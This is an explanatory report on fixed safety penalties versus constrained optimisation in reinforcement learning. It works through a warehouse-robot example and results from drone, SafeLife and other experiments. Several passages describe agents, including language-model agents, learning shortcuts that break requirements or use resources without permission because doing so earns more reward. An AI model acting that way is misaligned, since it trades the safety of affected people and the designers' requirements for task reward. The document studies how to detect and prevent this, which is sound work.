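# Safety penalties and safety constraints in reinforcement learning: when violations rise along with task success

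## Task reward, safety cost and penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated building or a set of software tools, and receives a number, the reward, which the designers set to be high when the task goes well. For example, a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse might receive 1 for every parcel that arrives on time and 0 for every late one.

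The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Today this is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, such as the robot's camera image or the latest output of a software tool, and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. An episode is one run through the task from start to finish, here a single delivery, and the return is the task reward summed over that episode. Chance affects what happens in the environment and often which action the policy picks, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Researchers therefore try to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes and is written J_r(π) for a policy π.

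Training raises this average in many small steps. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy. The training algorithm compares how much reward different actions led to, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make actions that did better than usual more probable and those that did worse less probable. The agent runs a new batch with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats hundreds or many thousands of times. The algorithm judges actions only by the reward. If the reward depends only on punctuality, and the warehouse robot gets a parcel to its shelf on time by driving through a group of people, the episode earns a high reward and the next policy is slightly more likely to do the same.

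### Measuring unsafe behaviour separately

Designers can measure unsafe behaviour with a number separate from the reward, called the cost, which measures only that. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements should be kept separate from task requirements, and they built Safety Gym on that principle. Safety Gym is a collection of simulated rooms in which robots must drive or walk to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding forbidden areas and fragile objects. At every time step the simulator outputs the reward and the cost separately, so an algorithm that ignores the cost trains only on the task. By default, the cost is 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

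The expected cost, J_c(π), is the total cost of an episode averaged over many episodes, just as J_r(π) is for reward. Its value depends on how the designer counts violations. In Safety Gym, a robot that spends ten time steps inside a forbidden circle incurs a cost of 10. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a language model to carry out jobs with software tools and assigned an episode a cost of 1 if the agent broke any requirement at any point, and 0 otherwise, so ten breaches cost as much as one. An agent that publishes a result with outdated evidence still incurs the cost even if it later renews the evidence.

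The main objection to the whole approach is that somebody has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets a kind of harm, the agent can cause it without adding to the measured cost, so the difficulty of specifying what people want may only have moved from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can learn a cost as well. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. That seems plausible for physical safety, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to record, which neither a penalty nor a limit can directly restrain.

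### Subtracting the cost or limiting it

Once the cost exists, training can use it in two ways. The simpler is a penalty. At each step the designer subtracts the cost, multiplied by a constant λ, from the task reward, so that the agent trains on r − λc in place of r. Summed over the episode and averaged, this makes the objective

maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π).

The penalty weight λ is the amount of task reward subtracted for each unit of cost. With λ = 2, a violation that costs 1 cancels the reward for two parcels delivered on time. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the agent trains on task reward alone and the algorithm receives no information about safety. In a run with a positive λ that turns out too small, the algorithm does receive this information, but with too little weight. The two trained agents may still behave much alike. Shen compares runs without a penalty to runs with λ = 1, subtracting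 the penalty once, at the end of the episode.

The other way is a constraint. The designer picks a limit d, the largest expected cost that is acceptable, and the problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This formulation is called the constrained Markov decision process. Ray and colleagues credit it to Altman's 1999 work and treat it as the standard one for their field. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Notation varies slightly. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses κ for the limit and defines a policy as feasible if its expected cost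 stays within κ. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

Under a penalty, enough extra task reward makes up for any amount of cost, whereas under a constraint no amount of return makes up for an expected cost above d. Once the expected cost is below d, a penalty still rewards reducing it further, but a constraint does not. Ray and colleagues regard this as an advantage of constraints, because safety requirements usually have a level at which they are satisfied, and going further below it makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

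However, the limit in this basic form applies to an average. If an episode can contain at most one violation, d = 0.1 allows a violation in one episode out of ten, so a feasible policy can still hurt someone. Since costs are never negative, only d = 0 rules out violations. Other versions of the constraint restrict single episodes more tightly, for example by capping the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a set threshold.

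Some limits produce behaviour that no penalty weight λ can reproduce. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a small example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step matters. Suppose three in four episodes begin on the left (the post doesn't specify the share). There the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or cross to the right, which earns a task reward of 1 and a score of −1 on a second, safety-like measure. An episode that begins on the right earns 1 on both. The constraint is that the second measure must average at least zero.

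The episodes that begin on the right contribute a quarter of a point per episode to the second measure. The constraint therefore allows the agent to cross in a quarter of all episodes, which is a third of those that begin on the left, and the best policy within the constraint crosses with probability 1/3. If a fixed weight λ replaces the constraint, crossing scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0. The best policy then always crosses when λ is below 1 and never crosses when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy scores the same, including the ones that break the constraint. So no fixed weight makes crossing a third of the time the only best policy.

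Few engineers want a robot that makes safety decisions at random, and randomised behaviour is, according to the post itself, hard to defend where people ask for accountability. The example still shows that a constraint is a different problem from a penalty, and that fixing a weight, even the ideal one, doesn't in general solve it. Algorithms for the constrained problem therefore do more than keep λ fixed. Some adjust the weight during training until the cost meets the limit, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update.

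### Four numbers and one example

The running example is a warehouse robot, with invented figures. The robot commits a violation when it comes closer to a person than the site's rules allow. It can take a careful route around the area where people walk or a shortcut straight through it. On the careful route, it delivers 60 of 100 parcels on time and commits no violations. On the shortcut, it delivers all 100 parcels on time but commits one violation in each of 50 episodes out of 100. The task reward is 1 for a parcel delivered on time and 0 for a late one, and each violation has a cost of 1.

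The robot's route through the crowd is also a shortcut in Shen's technical sense, a way of getting more reward by bypassing a requirement. In Shen's tasks, the agent can meet the requirement and still do the job, but some violating behaviour earns more reward than any compliant behaviour could. The robot can keep its distance from people and still deliver parcels, but it delivers fewer of them on time. If it could deliver parcels only by going through the crowd, the task would be at fault.

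| | Careful route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (share of parcels on time) | 60% | 100% |
| Average return, J_r | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average penalised reward, J_r − λJ_c | 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.5λ |
| Violation rate (share of episodes with a violation) | 0% | 50% |

Success rate and return agree in this table only because the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. In the Safety Gym benchmark, the robot also gets a bonus for moving towards its goal, so its return can grow before it reaches the goal. The penalised reward combines return and the safety penalty, so a rise during training doesn't by itself show whether the agent is doing the task better or violating less. It can rise while violations become more frequent if return increases by more than the penalty does. Which of the two routes has the higher penalised reward depends on λ.

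The violation rate also differs from the average cost, because it counts episodes with at least one violation, while the cost may count each violation. Both are 0.5 for the shortcut because no episode contains more than one violation. If the same 50 violations had occurred in ten episodes, with five in each, J_c would still be 0.5 but the violation rate would be 10%.

People who report that an agent "succeeds" normally give only its task reward. In one of Shen's tests, the agent had to finish computing jobs without exceeding a limit on outside requests. Three versions of the same language model each made 48 attempts, and all three reached the minimum goal every time, so their success rates were identical. The untrained version broke a requirement in 27.1% of attempts, the version trained on task reward alone in 75.0%, and the version trained with a penalty in 8.3%.

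The gap between task success and safety is easiest to overlook when breaking a rule doesn't affect the outcome. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with such rules, gives the examples of checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that has just been refused. An agent can ignore both and still finish the job. In the paper, agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules while doing so. For such rules, the success rate doesn't show whether an agent complies, no matter how many episodes are run.

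Suppose a training run begins with a policy π₀ and ends with a policy π₁. The rest of the report is about two questions. Can π₁ have both a higher success rate and a higher violation rate than π₀? Does the answer depend on whether the run maximised J_r − λJ_c with a fixed weight λ, or maximised J_r subject to J_c ≤ d?

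## Choosing a fixed penalty and its weight

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to decide before training which events to penalize and how heavily. The two decisions depend on each other, since a penalty with a weight of 1 has a far greater effect if it applies at every unsafe time step than if it applies at most once per episode.

### What the agent pays for

Suppose the warehouse robot comes too close to one person for 20 time steps, moves away, and later comes too close to someone else for 5. The penalty for the episode is 25λ if the cost is 1 per unsafe time step, 2λ if it is 1 per event, and λ if it is 1 per episode with any violation.

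A per-step penalty gives the robot a reason to back away quickly, but it penalizes short violations lightly, and a short violation can do as much damage as a long one. A per-event penalty treats every approach alike, but somebody has to define where one event ends and the next begins. A per-episode penalty is λ for the first violation and zero for later ones, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no further reason to be careful until the episode ends. However, the agent can't reduce this penalty by being quick or by undoing the damage afterwards. A penalty like Shen's also comes only at the end of the episode, so the training algorithm needs many episodes to work out which actions caused the violation. That is easier when the penalty comes at the step where the violation happens.

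The penalty can also depend on severity. If every violation gets the same penalty, a robot that passes ten centimetres too close is penalised as much as one that hits somebody. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested graded penalties on small drones with a safety filter, a program that uses a model of the drone to predict whether a proposed action would lead outside the permitted limits and, if so, replaces it with the closest safe action. Some earlier researchers had subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the filter corrected an action. Subtracting the squared size of the correction, which measures how unsafe the proposed action was, worked best in the paper's experiments.

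A graded cost can even start before the violation. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained simulated robots with a cost that is 0 at some distance from the unsafe region and rises to 1 at the region's edge. Their algorithm uses this cost to help decide when a backup controller takes over from the agent. On a simple point-shaped robot, all three versions of the algorithm performed well with the graded cost, but with a binary (0-or-1) cost, only the version with an accurate model of the robot combined high returns with safe training. A small prediction error changes a graded cost slightly but can flip a binary cost from 0 to 1.

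The designer must also choose whether a violation ends the episode. If it does, the agent loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps, which acts as an extra penalty of varying size. A warehouse robot that comes too close to someone loses the delivery reward if this happens just before the delivery, but not if it happens just after. Ending the episode can also give the agent a reason to cause a violation. If the designer subtracts 0.01 per second to discourage delay, a robot with 200 seconds left and little chance of delivering avoids losing 2 points by causing a violation immediately.

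Ending an episode at the first violation can also leave the agent with too little experience. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this prevented training from converging when no filter corrected the drone's actions, so they let episodes continue after a violation. Training probably failed to converge because an untrained drone breaks a limit almost immediately and then never practises the rest of its flight.

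Finally, most algorithms discount future rewards and penalties. They multiply a reward or penalty that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later penalties count for less. Wagener and colleagues show the consequence with a small constructed problem. The agent can earn 1 immediately by starting down a path that leads, after T steps, to an unavoidable penalty P, or earn 0 by staying off it. Starting down the path is worth 1 − γᵀP, so the penalty deters the agent only if P is greater than 1/γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, P must exceed 2.7 if the penalty is 100 steps away, 152 if it is 500 steps away, and about 23,000 if it is 1,000 steps away. For any finite penalty, a long enough path makes the violation worthwhile. Very large penalties also cause a problem, because they make the estimates the algorithm learns from vary greatly between batches of episodes.

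### The break-even weight

In the warehouse, the careful route has an average penalised reward of 0.6 whatever λ is, and the shortcut has 1.0 − 0.5λ. The careful route is better when

1.0 − 0.5λ < 0.6, that is, when λ > 0.8.

At λ = 0.5 the shortcut still wins with 0.75. At λ = 1 it scores 0.5 and loses. The same calculation works for any two policies. If policy A has both a higher return and a higher cost than policy B, then B has the higher penalised reward exactly when

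λ > [J_r(A) − J_r(B)] / [J_c(A) − J_c(B)].

The break-even weight is therefore the extra return that the agent gets for each extra unit of cost, here 0.4/0.5.

Shen derives a corresponding condition for a binary penalty that applies once per episode. Let V_s* be the highest reward that any rule-breaking way of doing the task can earn, and V_c* the highest reward that any compliant way can earn. The penalty leaves all compliant rewards as they were and lowers all violating ones by the same λ, so the best violating execution now scores V_s* − λ. The best compliant one beats it exactly when

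λ > V_s* − V_c*.

A fixed penalty doesn't change how the violating executions rank against each other, so an agent that breaks the rules anyway still gains most from the one with the highest task reward.

Shen's condition doesn't divide by the probability of a violation because a violating execution is certain to contain one. If the warehouse shortcut always led to a violation, any λ above 0.4, the difference in return, would be enough. But the robot incurs the penalty on only half of its trips along the shortcut, so λ has to be twice as large. If only one trip in 100 led to a violation, λ would have to exceed 40. A weight that deters frequent violations can therefore fail to deter rare ones, which is a problem because the rarest accidents are often the worst.

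Designers rarely know the gap between the best violating and the best compliant reward beforehand, because finding both rewards would require them to know already how well an agent can do with and without breaking the rules. Shen's tasks are unusual because each has a known upper limit on the compliant reward and a known violating execution that exceeds it. The difference between these two rewards is the minimum size of the gap. A violation with an even higher reward may exist, so a λ that covers the known gap may still be too small. If an agent trains on many tasks with a single λ, that λ must exceed the largest gap among them.

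If the total reward has a known minimum and maximum, the designer can set λ above the difference between them. With a reward of 0 or 1 per parcel, a λ of just over 1 outweighs any gain from a violation that is certain to happen. This doesn't work for violations that happen only with some probability, as the figure of 40 shows. A high weight also causes problems early in training. Suppose that over 100 episodes, the untrained robot delivers 10 parcels on time and commits one violation in each of 20 episodes, whichever route it tries. Its average penalised reward is 0.1 − 0.2λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 0.5, while a robot that stays parked scores 0. Any weight above 0.8, the level needed to make the shortcut unattractive in the end, therefore makes parking the better option at the start. If the robot learns to stay parked, it never learns the careful route.

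The gap also changes as the agent learns. For a robot that has mastered the shortcut but so far delivers only 20 of 100 parcels by the careful route, the break-even weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, twice its final value.

### Penalties that are exact at a finite weight

If no violations are allowed, a λ above the break-even weight makes a compliant policy optimal. Suppose instead that the site accepts some violations, say up to an average cost of d = 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut in a share p of its episodes, its return is 0.6 + 0.4p and its cost is 0.5p. The limit therefore allows p up to 0.2, which gives a return of 0.68. As in the earlier example with two states, no fixed λ makes this mixed policy the only optimal policy.

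A designer can instead penalise only the excess over the limit. The penalty λ·max(0, J_c − d) is zero up to p = 0.2. Beyond that point, raising p adds return at a rate of 0.4 and penalty at a rate of 0.5λ, so the best policy is p = 0.2 for any λ above 0.8. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because at a finite weight the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty smooth, but the robot then stays above the limit for every finite weight. Above the limit, the objective becomes 0.6 + 0.4p − λ(0.5p − 0.1)², and setting its derivative to zero gives an excess cost of 0.4/λ. The robot's average cost is therefore 0.14 with λ = 10 and 0.104 with λ = 100, instead of 0.1. This happens because a squared penalty is almost flat just beyond the limit, so a tiny excess adds almost no penalty but still increases return at the full rate. The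 non-smooth penalty avoids this because its slope jumps from 0 to λ at the limit.

The jump makes optimisation harder because a training algorithm that takes steps of a certain size can keep crossing back and forth over the limit. The penalty on the excess also depends on the average cost, which the algorithm has to estimate from a batch of episodes, whereas an ordinary penalty can be subtracted from the reward at each step of an episode.

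Another option is to lower the break-even weight by making violations unprofitable. If a safety filter replaces every unsafe action during training, the drone gains nothing by proposing one, so in theory any positive penalty on corrections leads to a policy that proposes only safe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument, but add that in practice the weight still affects what the drone learns and nothing guarantees a safe result.

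Wagener and colleagues prove a comparable result for their algorithm. When the agent proposes an action that is too much riskier than the backup controller's, the backup takes over, and the episode is recorded in the agent's training data as ending there with a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that the task reward is never negative. An agent that can always choose an action that doesn't trigger the backup can therefore earn at least 0 by continuing, so even a tiny penalty makes triggering the backup the worse choice. If the agent can reach situations where every action triggers the backup, the result no longer holds, and reward earned earlier may again make up for the penalty.

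### What happened when researchers varied the weight

In their drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the ordinary penalty directly by training a simulated four-rotor drone to fly a figure eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 time steps for being close to this path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limits. Whenever a drone broke the limits, the researchers subtracted a constant β, which is equivalent to the penalty weight λ. They trained five drones at each weight without the safety filter. The returns below exclude the penalty.

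| β | Share of training steps with a violation | Return after training, filter off | Return after training, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| 0.01 | 78.0% | 229.0 | 208.3 |
| 0.1 | 67.0% | 222.2 | 210.3 |
| 1 | 74.5% | 206.8 | 199.1 |

Violations during training fell until β reached 0.1 and then rose again. The rise may be due to chance, because the runs with β = 1 differed from one another by about ten percentage points. These figures also cover all of training, including the early stage when the drone could barely fly. In tests with the filter off after training, every policy still broke the limits, but less often at higher weights. Above β = 1, training didn't converge.

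The same experiment also tested four values of a weight called α, which applies to the filter's corrections. Only about 0.22% of training steps broke the limits, whether α was 0.1 or 100. The rate was this low because the filter replaced unsafe actions throughout training, so these figures aren't evidence that a heavier penalty makes an agent safer. The weight did change how much the drone depended on the filter. With the filter off, drones trained at α = 0.1 and α = 1 had average returns of only 11.2 and 31.2, compared with 210.7 at α = 10.

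The same penalty weight can reduce violations much more in one task than in another. For a simpler task, the researchers trained policies in simulation to fly a drone in a flat figure eight, then tested them on a real quadrotor. A penalty weight of β = 1 reduced violations during training from 47.7% to 14.3% of steps and raised the return in the real flights from 263.5 to 311.7 out of a possible 375. In the harder simulated task, the same weight reduced violations only from 82.8% to 74.5%.

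In other tasks the effect of the weight is abrupt. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep of penalty weights in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The penalty applied to side effects, meaning damage to patterns that the agent should have left alone. When the task was to remove certain patterns, the exact weight made little difference as long as it was small. Performance dropped quickly from about λ = 0.35, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. No weight in between gave a good compromise, since side effects improved only after performance had collapsed.

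No penalty weight worked well in two other SafeLife tasks either. When agents had to create patterns, they achieved moderately high reward or few side effects, but never both, and they all scored worse than an agent that does nothing on a measure combining the two. When agents had to find an exit, they could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that recover from damage. Higher penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but at no weight did the agents reliably learn to take the yellow route. Also varying the discount factor had only a weak effect on the overall score. In this last task, the agents apparently failed to learn the difference between the two kinds of pattern, a problem that raising the penalty doesn't solve.

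Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied κ, which sets the size of a safety margin. Their agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings and has to keep the predicted cost below a limit. They add the margin to the predicted cost to allow for errors in the model. Choosing κ poses a similar problem to choosing the penalty weight λ, although κ does not reduce the reward. They tested it on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, which earned reward for running fast but had to keep its speed cost below 152.

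| κ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Training episodes with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 |

At κ = 10 the runner hardly moved. At κ = 1 it was safe but stayed well below the permitted speed, which suggests a better value lies between 0.1 and 1. A version that adjusted κ during training reached a return of 1,456.3 with violations in 1.7 episodes on average. A higher, more cautious κ was not always safer. In a car-racing task where the wheels must never skid, Ma and colleagues counted 30.3 training episodes with a violation at κ = 1 and 52.0 at κ = 10.

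Wagener and colleagues also tested a true penalty on the half-cheetah. They required one part of its body to stay within a certain range of heights and varied the penalty for triggering the backup. As expected, larger penalties lowered the return and made the trained half-cheetah safer. They also made it learn safe behaviour sooner. How large the penalty had to be depended on the rule that triggered the backup. Any penalty above zero was enough when the rule looked 16 steps ahead, but a relatively large one was needed when it looked only one step ahead, probably because the half-cheetah was often already falling by the time the rule triggered the backup and had no safe action left.

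Safety doesn't always reduce performance, though most of these results suggest that it does. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole with one millimetre of clearance. The reward included 200 points for completing the task and, in one version, −10 for a safety violation such as a collision, defined as contact above a maximum force. They compared versions with and without this penalty, using eight ways of controlling the arm and three training sessions for each. Collisions ended the episode in both versions.

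With one of the better controllers, the arm reached a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and up to 20,000 without it. It also collided 300 times per session instead of 462. All eight controllers had fewer collisions with the penalty, by 1% to 53%. The comparison of learning speed probably understates the benefit, since collisions lowered the reward only in the version with the penalty.

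This task differs from others in that a collision stops the arm from finishing. The arm can't earn more by hitting things, so the penalty and the task reward favour the same behaviour, and the −10 gives the arm useful feedback long before it first gets the peg in. With some of the controllers, ending the episode wasn't enough, and without the penalty the arm kept colliding early and learned little from it. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues tried only one penalty size, so the study doesn't show how much larger it could have been before the arm started to avoid contact altogether.

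### Whether trying out weights is enough

Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because nobody can check before training which weight will produce the level of safety they want. The warehouse manager may decide that at most one delivery in 100 can break the distance rule. No general formula converts this limit into a value of λ, but a constraint can use it directly.

A designer can choose the penalty weight without a formula when violations during training do no harm. In a simulator, the designer can train agents at a range of weights, measure how often each one breaks the rules, and keep the most successful agent among those that are safe enough. This works well for many simulated tasks because the designer measures the safety of the finished policy instead of having to predict it from the weight.

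Searching for a weight takes many training runs, however. The four weights in the drone table took 20. A weight found this way also applies only to the reward and task used in the search. If the warehouse raises the reward per parcel from 1 to 2, the break-even weight rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and a robot trained with the old λ = 1 goes back to the shortcut. In tasks like the SafeLife ones, a finer search may not find a better weight. The search is also dangerous for a machine that has to learn in the real world, because every run with too small a weight produces the violations that the penalty should prevent. Even with the best of the four weights in the harder drone task, the drone spent two thirds of its training outside the limits.

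## How success and violations rise together

An update to the policy raises the penalised reward, J_r − λJ_c, whenever the task reward it adds is greater than λ times the cost it adds:

ΔJ_r > λΔJ_c,

where Δ is the change from the old policy to the new one. If both changes are positive and the inequality holds, return, cost and penalised reward all go up. The training algorithm has then done exactly what the designer asked for.

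This happens to the warehouse robot at λ = 0.5. It starts on the careful route and, over many updates, takes the shortcut in a growing share of episodes.

| Share of episodes on the shortcut | Success rate | Violations per episode | Penalised reward | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

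Success and penalised reward improve at every stage, while safe completion (the share of episodes with an on-time delivery and no violation) falls. By the end, the robot makes 40 more deliveries per 100 episodes than at the start, but 50 of its deliveries involve a violation, so the number without one falls by 10. A designer can see the rise in violations by plotting the return alongside the penalised reward, because the gap between the two curves is λJ_c, which grows from 0 to 0.25.

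The break-even weight is 0.8 because the shortcut brings 0.8 extra deliveries per violation. With no penalty (λ = 0), the robot would take the shortcut for even one extra delivery, however many violations it caused. At λ = 0.5, it takes the shortcut only if each violation brings at least half an extra delivery. That penalty would deter shortcuts that gain less than this, but it is too small to deter one that gains 0.8.

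Success and violations can also rise together under a constraint, but only until violations reach the limit. With d = 0.1, they reach it at a success rate of 0.68.

### A more capable agent at the same weight

In the table, success and violations rise together because the robot changes its route. They can also rise together because the agent gets better at its task, and the same amount of risk then brings more reward.

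Take an agent whose task score is k√C when it commits C violations per episode on average, with k standing for its skill. The square root means that the first violations add the most and later ones add less and less, as when the first corner that a driver cuts saves the most time. The penalised score is k√C − λC. Its derivative, k/(2√C) − λ, is zero at

C = (k/2λ)²,

which is the number of violations that maximises the penalised score.

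At λ = 1 and k = 1, the best policy commits 0.25 violations per episode and scores 0.5. If skill k doubles to 2 and the penalty stays the same, the best policy commits 1 violation per episode and scores 2, so both violations and score quadruple. An agent with k = 2 that stayed at 0.25 violations would score 1, still twice the original score, but the designer would have to double λ to 2 to get that result.

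In this model, the agent at the optimum commits 1/(2λ) violations per point of score, regardless of its skill. With a fixed weight, the number of violations therefore grows in proportion to the score. Here the ratio is 0.5 both before and after the improvement, so anyone who monitors only the ratio will miss that violations have quadrupled.

Greater skill leads to more violations only where it raises the reward for risky behaviour relative to safe behaviour. If the total score is a + k√C and training raises only a, the score the agent can earn without any risk, the best C stays the same. In the warehouse, this kind of progress can even make the careful route better than the shortcut. A robot that learns to deliver 80 of 100 parcels on time by the careful route has a penalised reward of 0.8 there, compared with 0.75 on the shortcut at λ = 0.5.

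### What causes a joint rise, and how to recognise it

Two rising curves don't show why the agent violates more often, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Violations and success may rise together because the agent has found a shortcut that increases its reward. In that case, the return climbs above the level that compliant behaviour can reach, and episodes with violations tend to have higher returns than those without. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for tutoring software, gives a clear example. The reward measured engagement, and a shortcut increased it more than sound teaching did. Agents trained without a constraint learned to take the shortcut almost every time, and their return reached 0.999, close to the maximum, with violations in nearly every episode. Agents with a constraint kept violations near zero after an early spike and settled at a return of 0.600, which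 is what theory predicts for a safe policy in that environment. The shortcut therefore added about 0.4 to the return. Because the unconstrained agents had no penalty at all, the result illustrates the pattern but doesn't show whether a small penalty would have prevented it.

Comparing episodes with and without violations can mislead, because the agent may simply make more mistakes in episodes where there is a lot to earn. In experiments where language-model agents did more useful work by using resources without permission, Shen uses a stricter test, which counts a violation as profitable only if the episode earned more than any compliant episode could have. Designers who don't know that maximum can estimate it roughly from the return of a second agent trained on the same task with a much higher penalty weight. If the second agent becomes too cautious, the estimate will be too low.

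Violations can also rise because the agent does more. Suppose an episode is now a whole warehouse shift. Early in training the robot makes 10 deliveries per shift and commits 2 violations, and later it makes 30 deliveries and commits 3. Violations per shift have risen by half, but violations per delivery have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. A rise in violations per episode is a sign of greater exposure if violations per delivery, per kilometre or per minute near people stay level or fall.

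Whether this is an improvement depends on how much work there is. If the warehouse ships 300 parcels a week, the early robot needs 30 shifts and commits 60 violations, while the later one needs 10 shifts and commits 30. If the robot instead works as many shifts as before and the company sells the extra capacity, the people on the floor experience 50% more violations.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced 25 text adventure games in which labels mark immoral actions, such as harming another character. Each episode gets an immorality score based on these labels. A language model proposed actions, and a reinforcement learning agent learned which to choose. For comparison, an untrained agent chose from the same kind of proposals. Some agents lost 0.5 points of reward for each action that a detector classified as immoral.

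| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed | Immorality per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| Trained on game score only | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Trained with penalty, language model as detector | 2.15 | 3.68% | 0.58 |
| Trained with penalty, games' own labels as detector | 1.26 | 3.64% | 0.35 |
| Walkthrough by a human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

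The agent trained on game score had 14% more immorality per episode than the untrained agent and made more than four times as much progress. The expert's walkthrough has by far the highest immorality per episode, because finishing these games involves some immoral acts, but the lowest per point of progress apart from one agent that used a different method. Getting further in the games doesn't explain all of the agents' immorality, however. Within an episode, their immorality grew steadily while their progress slowed, so some of the late immoral actions gained them very little.

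A third cause is that the agent at first lacks the skill to reach any hazard. A robot that can't yet steer out of its charging bay never meets a person, so it commits no violations. In the logs, success and violations both stay near zero, then jump at about the same time. Before the jump the agent isn't penalized, so it learns nothing about keeping its distance, however large the penalty weight λ is. It has to learn that afterward. λ is probably large enough if violations then fall while success keeps rising, and probably too small if they level off at a high rate. The designer can check this explanation by starting some episodes right next to the hazard. If an early policy violates as often there as a later one, its low violation rate in ordinary episodes came from inability to reach the hazard rather than from caution.

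Finally, the cost signal may miss some violations. The logged cost then stays flat or falls as success rises, and people can detect the rise in the true rate only through an independent check, such as reviewing a sample of episodes. The two penalised agents in the table show the effect of a poor detector. They had the same penalty and made almost the same progress, but the agent that used a language model as its detector had an immorality score 70% higher than the agent that used the games' own labels. The language model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. Both agents' immorality scores stayed below the untrained agent's, so this isn't itself a joint rise. With a poor detector, however, a larger λ can make unrecorded violations more attractive relative to recorded ones.

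A rising penalty multiplier is easy to mistake for a rising violation rate. The multiplier is the penalty weight, which some algorithms adjust during training. They raise it whenever the average cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling. With a limit of 0.1 and average costs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three successive batches, the multiplier rises three times although violations have more than halved. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar case, in which the agent at first followed the demand for power closely and broke the plant's temperature limits. As training went on, the multipliers grew and the agent came to follow demand only where it could do so within the limits.

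*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes how both the cost and the multiplier λ can oscillate throughout training when the multiplier is adjusted in the standard way. Comparing the cost at only two points can therefore suggest a rise or fall that isn't there. The penalised reward is an even worse guide in these runs, because its definition changes whenever λ does.

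### When success and violations can't rise together

If λ is greater than every exchange rate available to the agent, any update that raises both return and cost lowers the penalised reward. An algorithm that improved the penalised reward at every step would therefore never raise both. Real algorithms estimate the effect of an update from a limited batch of episodes, so some updates lower the penalised reward, but later ones should correct this.

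For some tasks no such λ exists. In the square-root model, the exchange rate for a small increase in risk is k/(2√C), which grows without limit as C approaches zero. An agent with no violations therefore gains by committing some, however large λ is. A very high λ makes the number of violations small but never zero.

When a sufficient penalty weight exists, it can work well throughout training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while keeping its body level. Trained on the task reward alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and broke its limits with an estimated probability of 0.85. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, it tilted by less than 10 degrees and committed fewer than three violations in over 25,000 time steps. The fixed penalty therefore kept violations from rising with task success, but the robot's final speed was only about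 0.3 metres per second. A method that adjusted the weights during training reached 0.6 metres per second with similarly few violations.

Another way to prevent it is to count a violation as a failure of the task. This is clearest when success means only that no violation occurred. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, trained a simulated car to drive in traffic and counted a test episode as a success if the car didn't collide with anything. They compared training runs of 20,000 and 50,000 steps.

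| Scenario | Success rate, 20,000 → 50,000 steps | Speed score | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% → 89% | 0.83 → 0.68 | 9.01 → 4.47 |
| Faster-running highway simulation | 64% → 79% | 0.74 → 0.64 | 7.68 → 3.61 |
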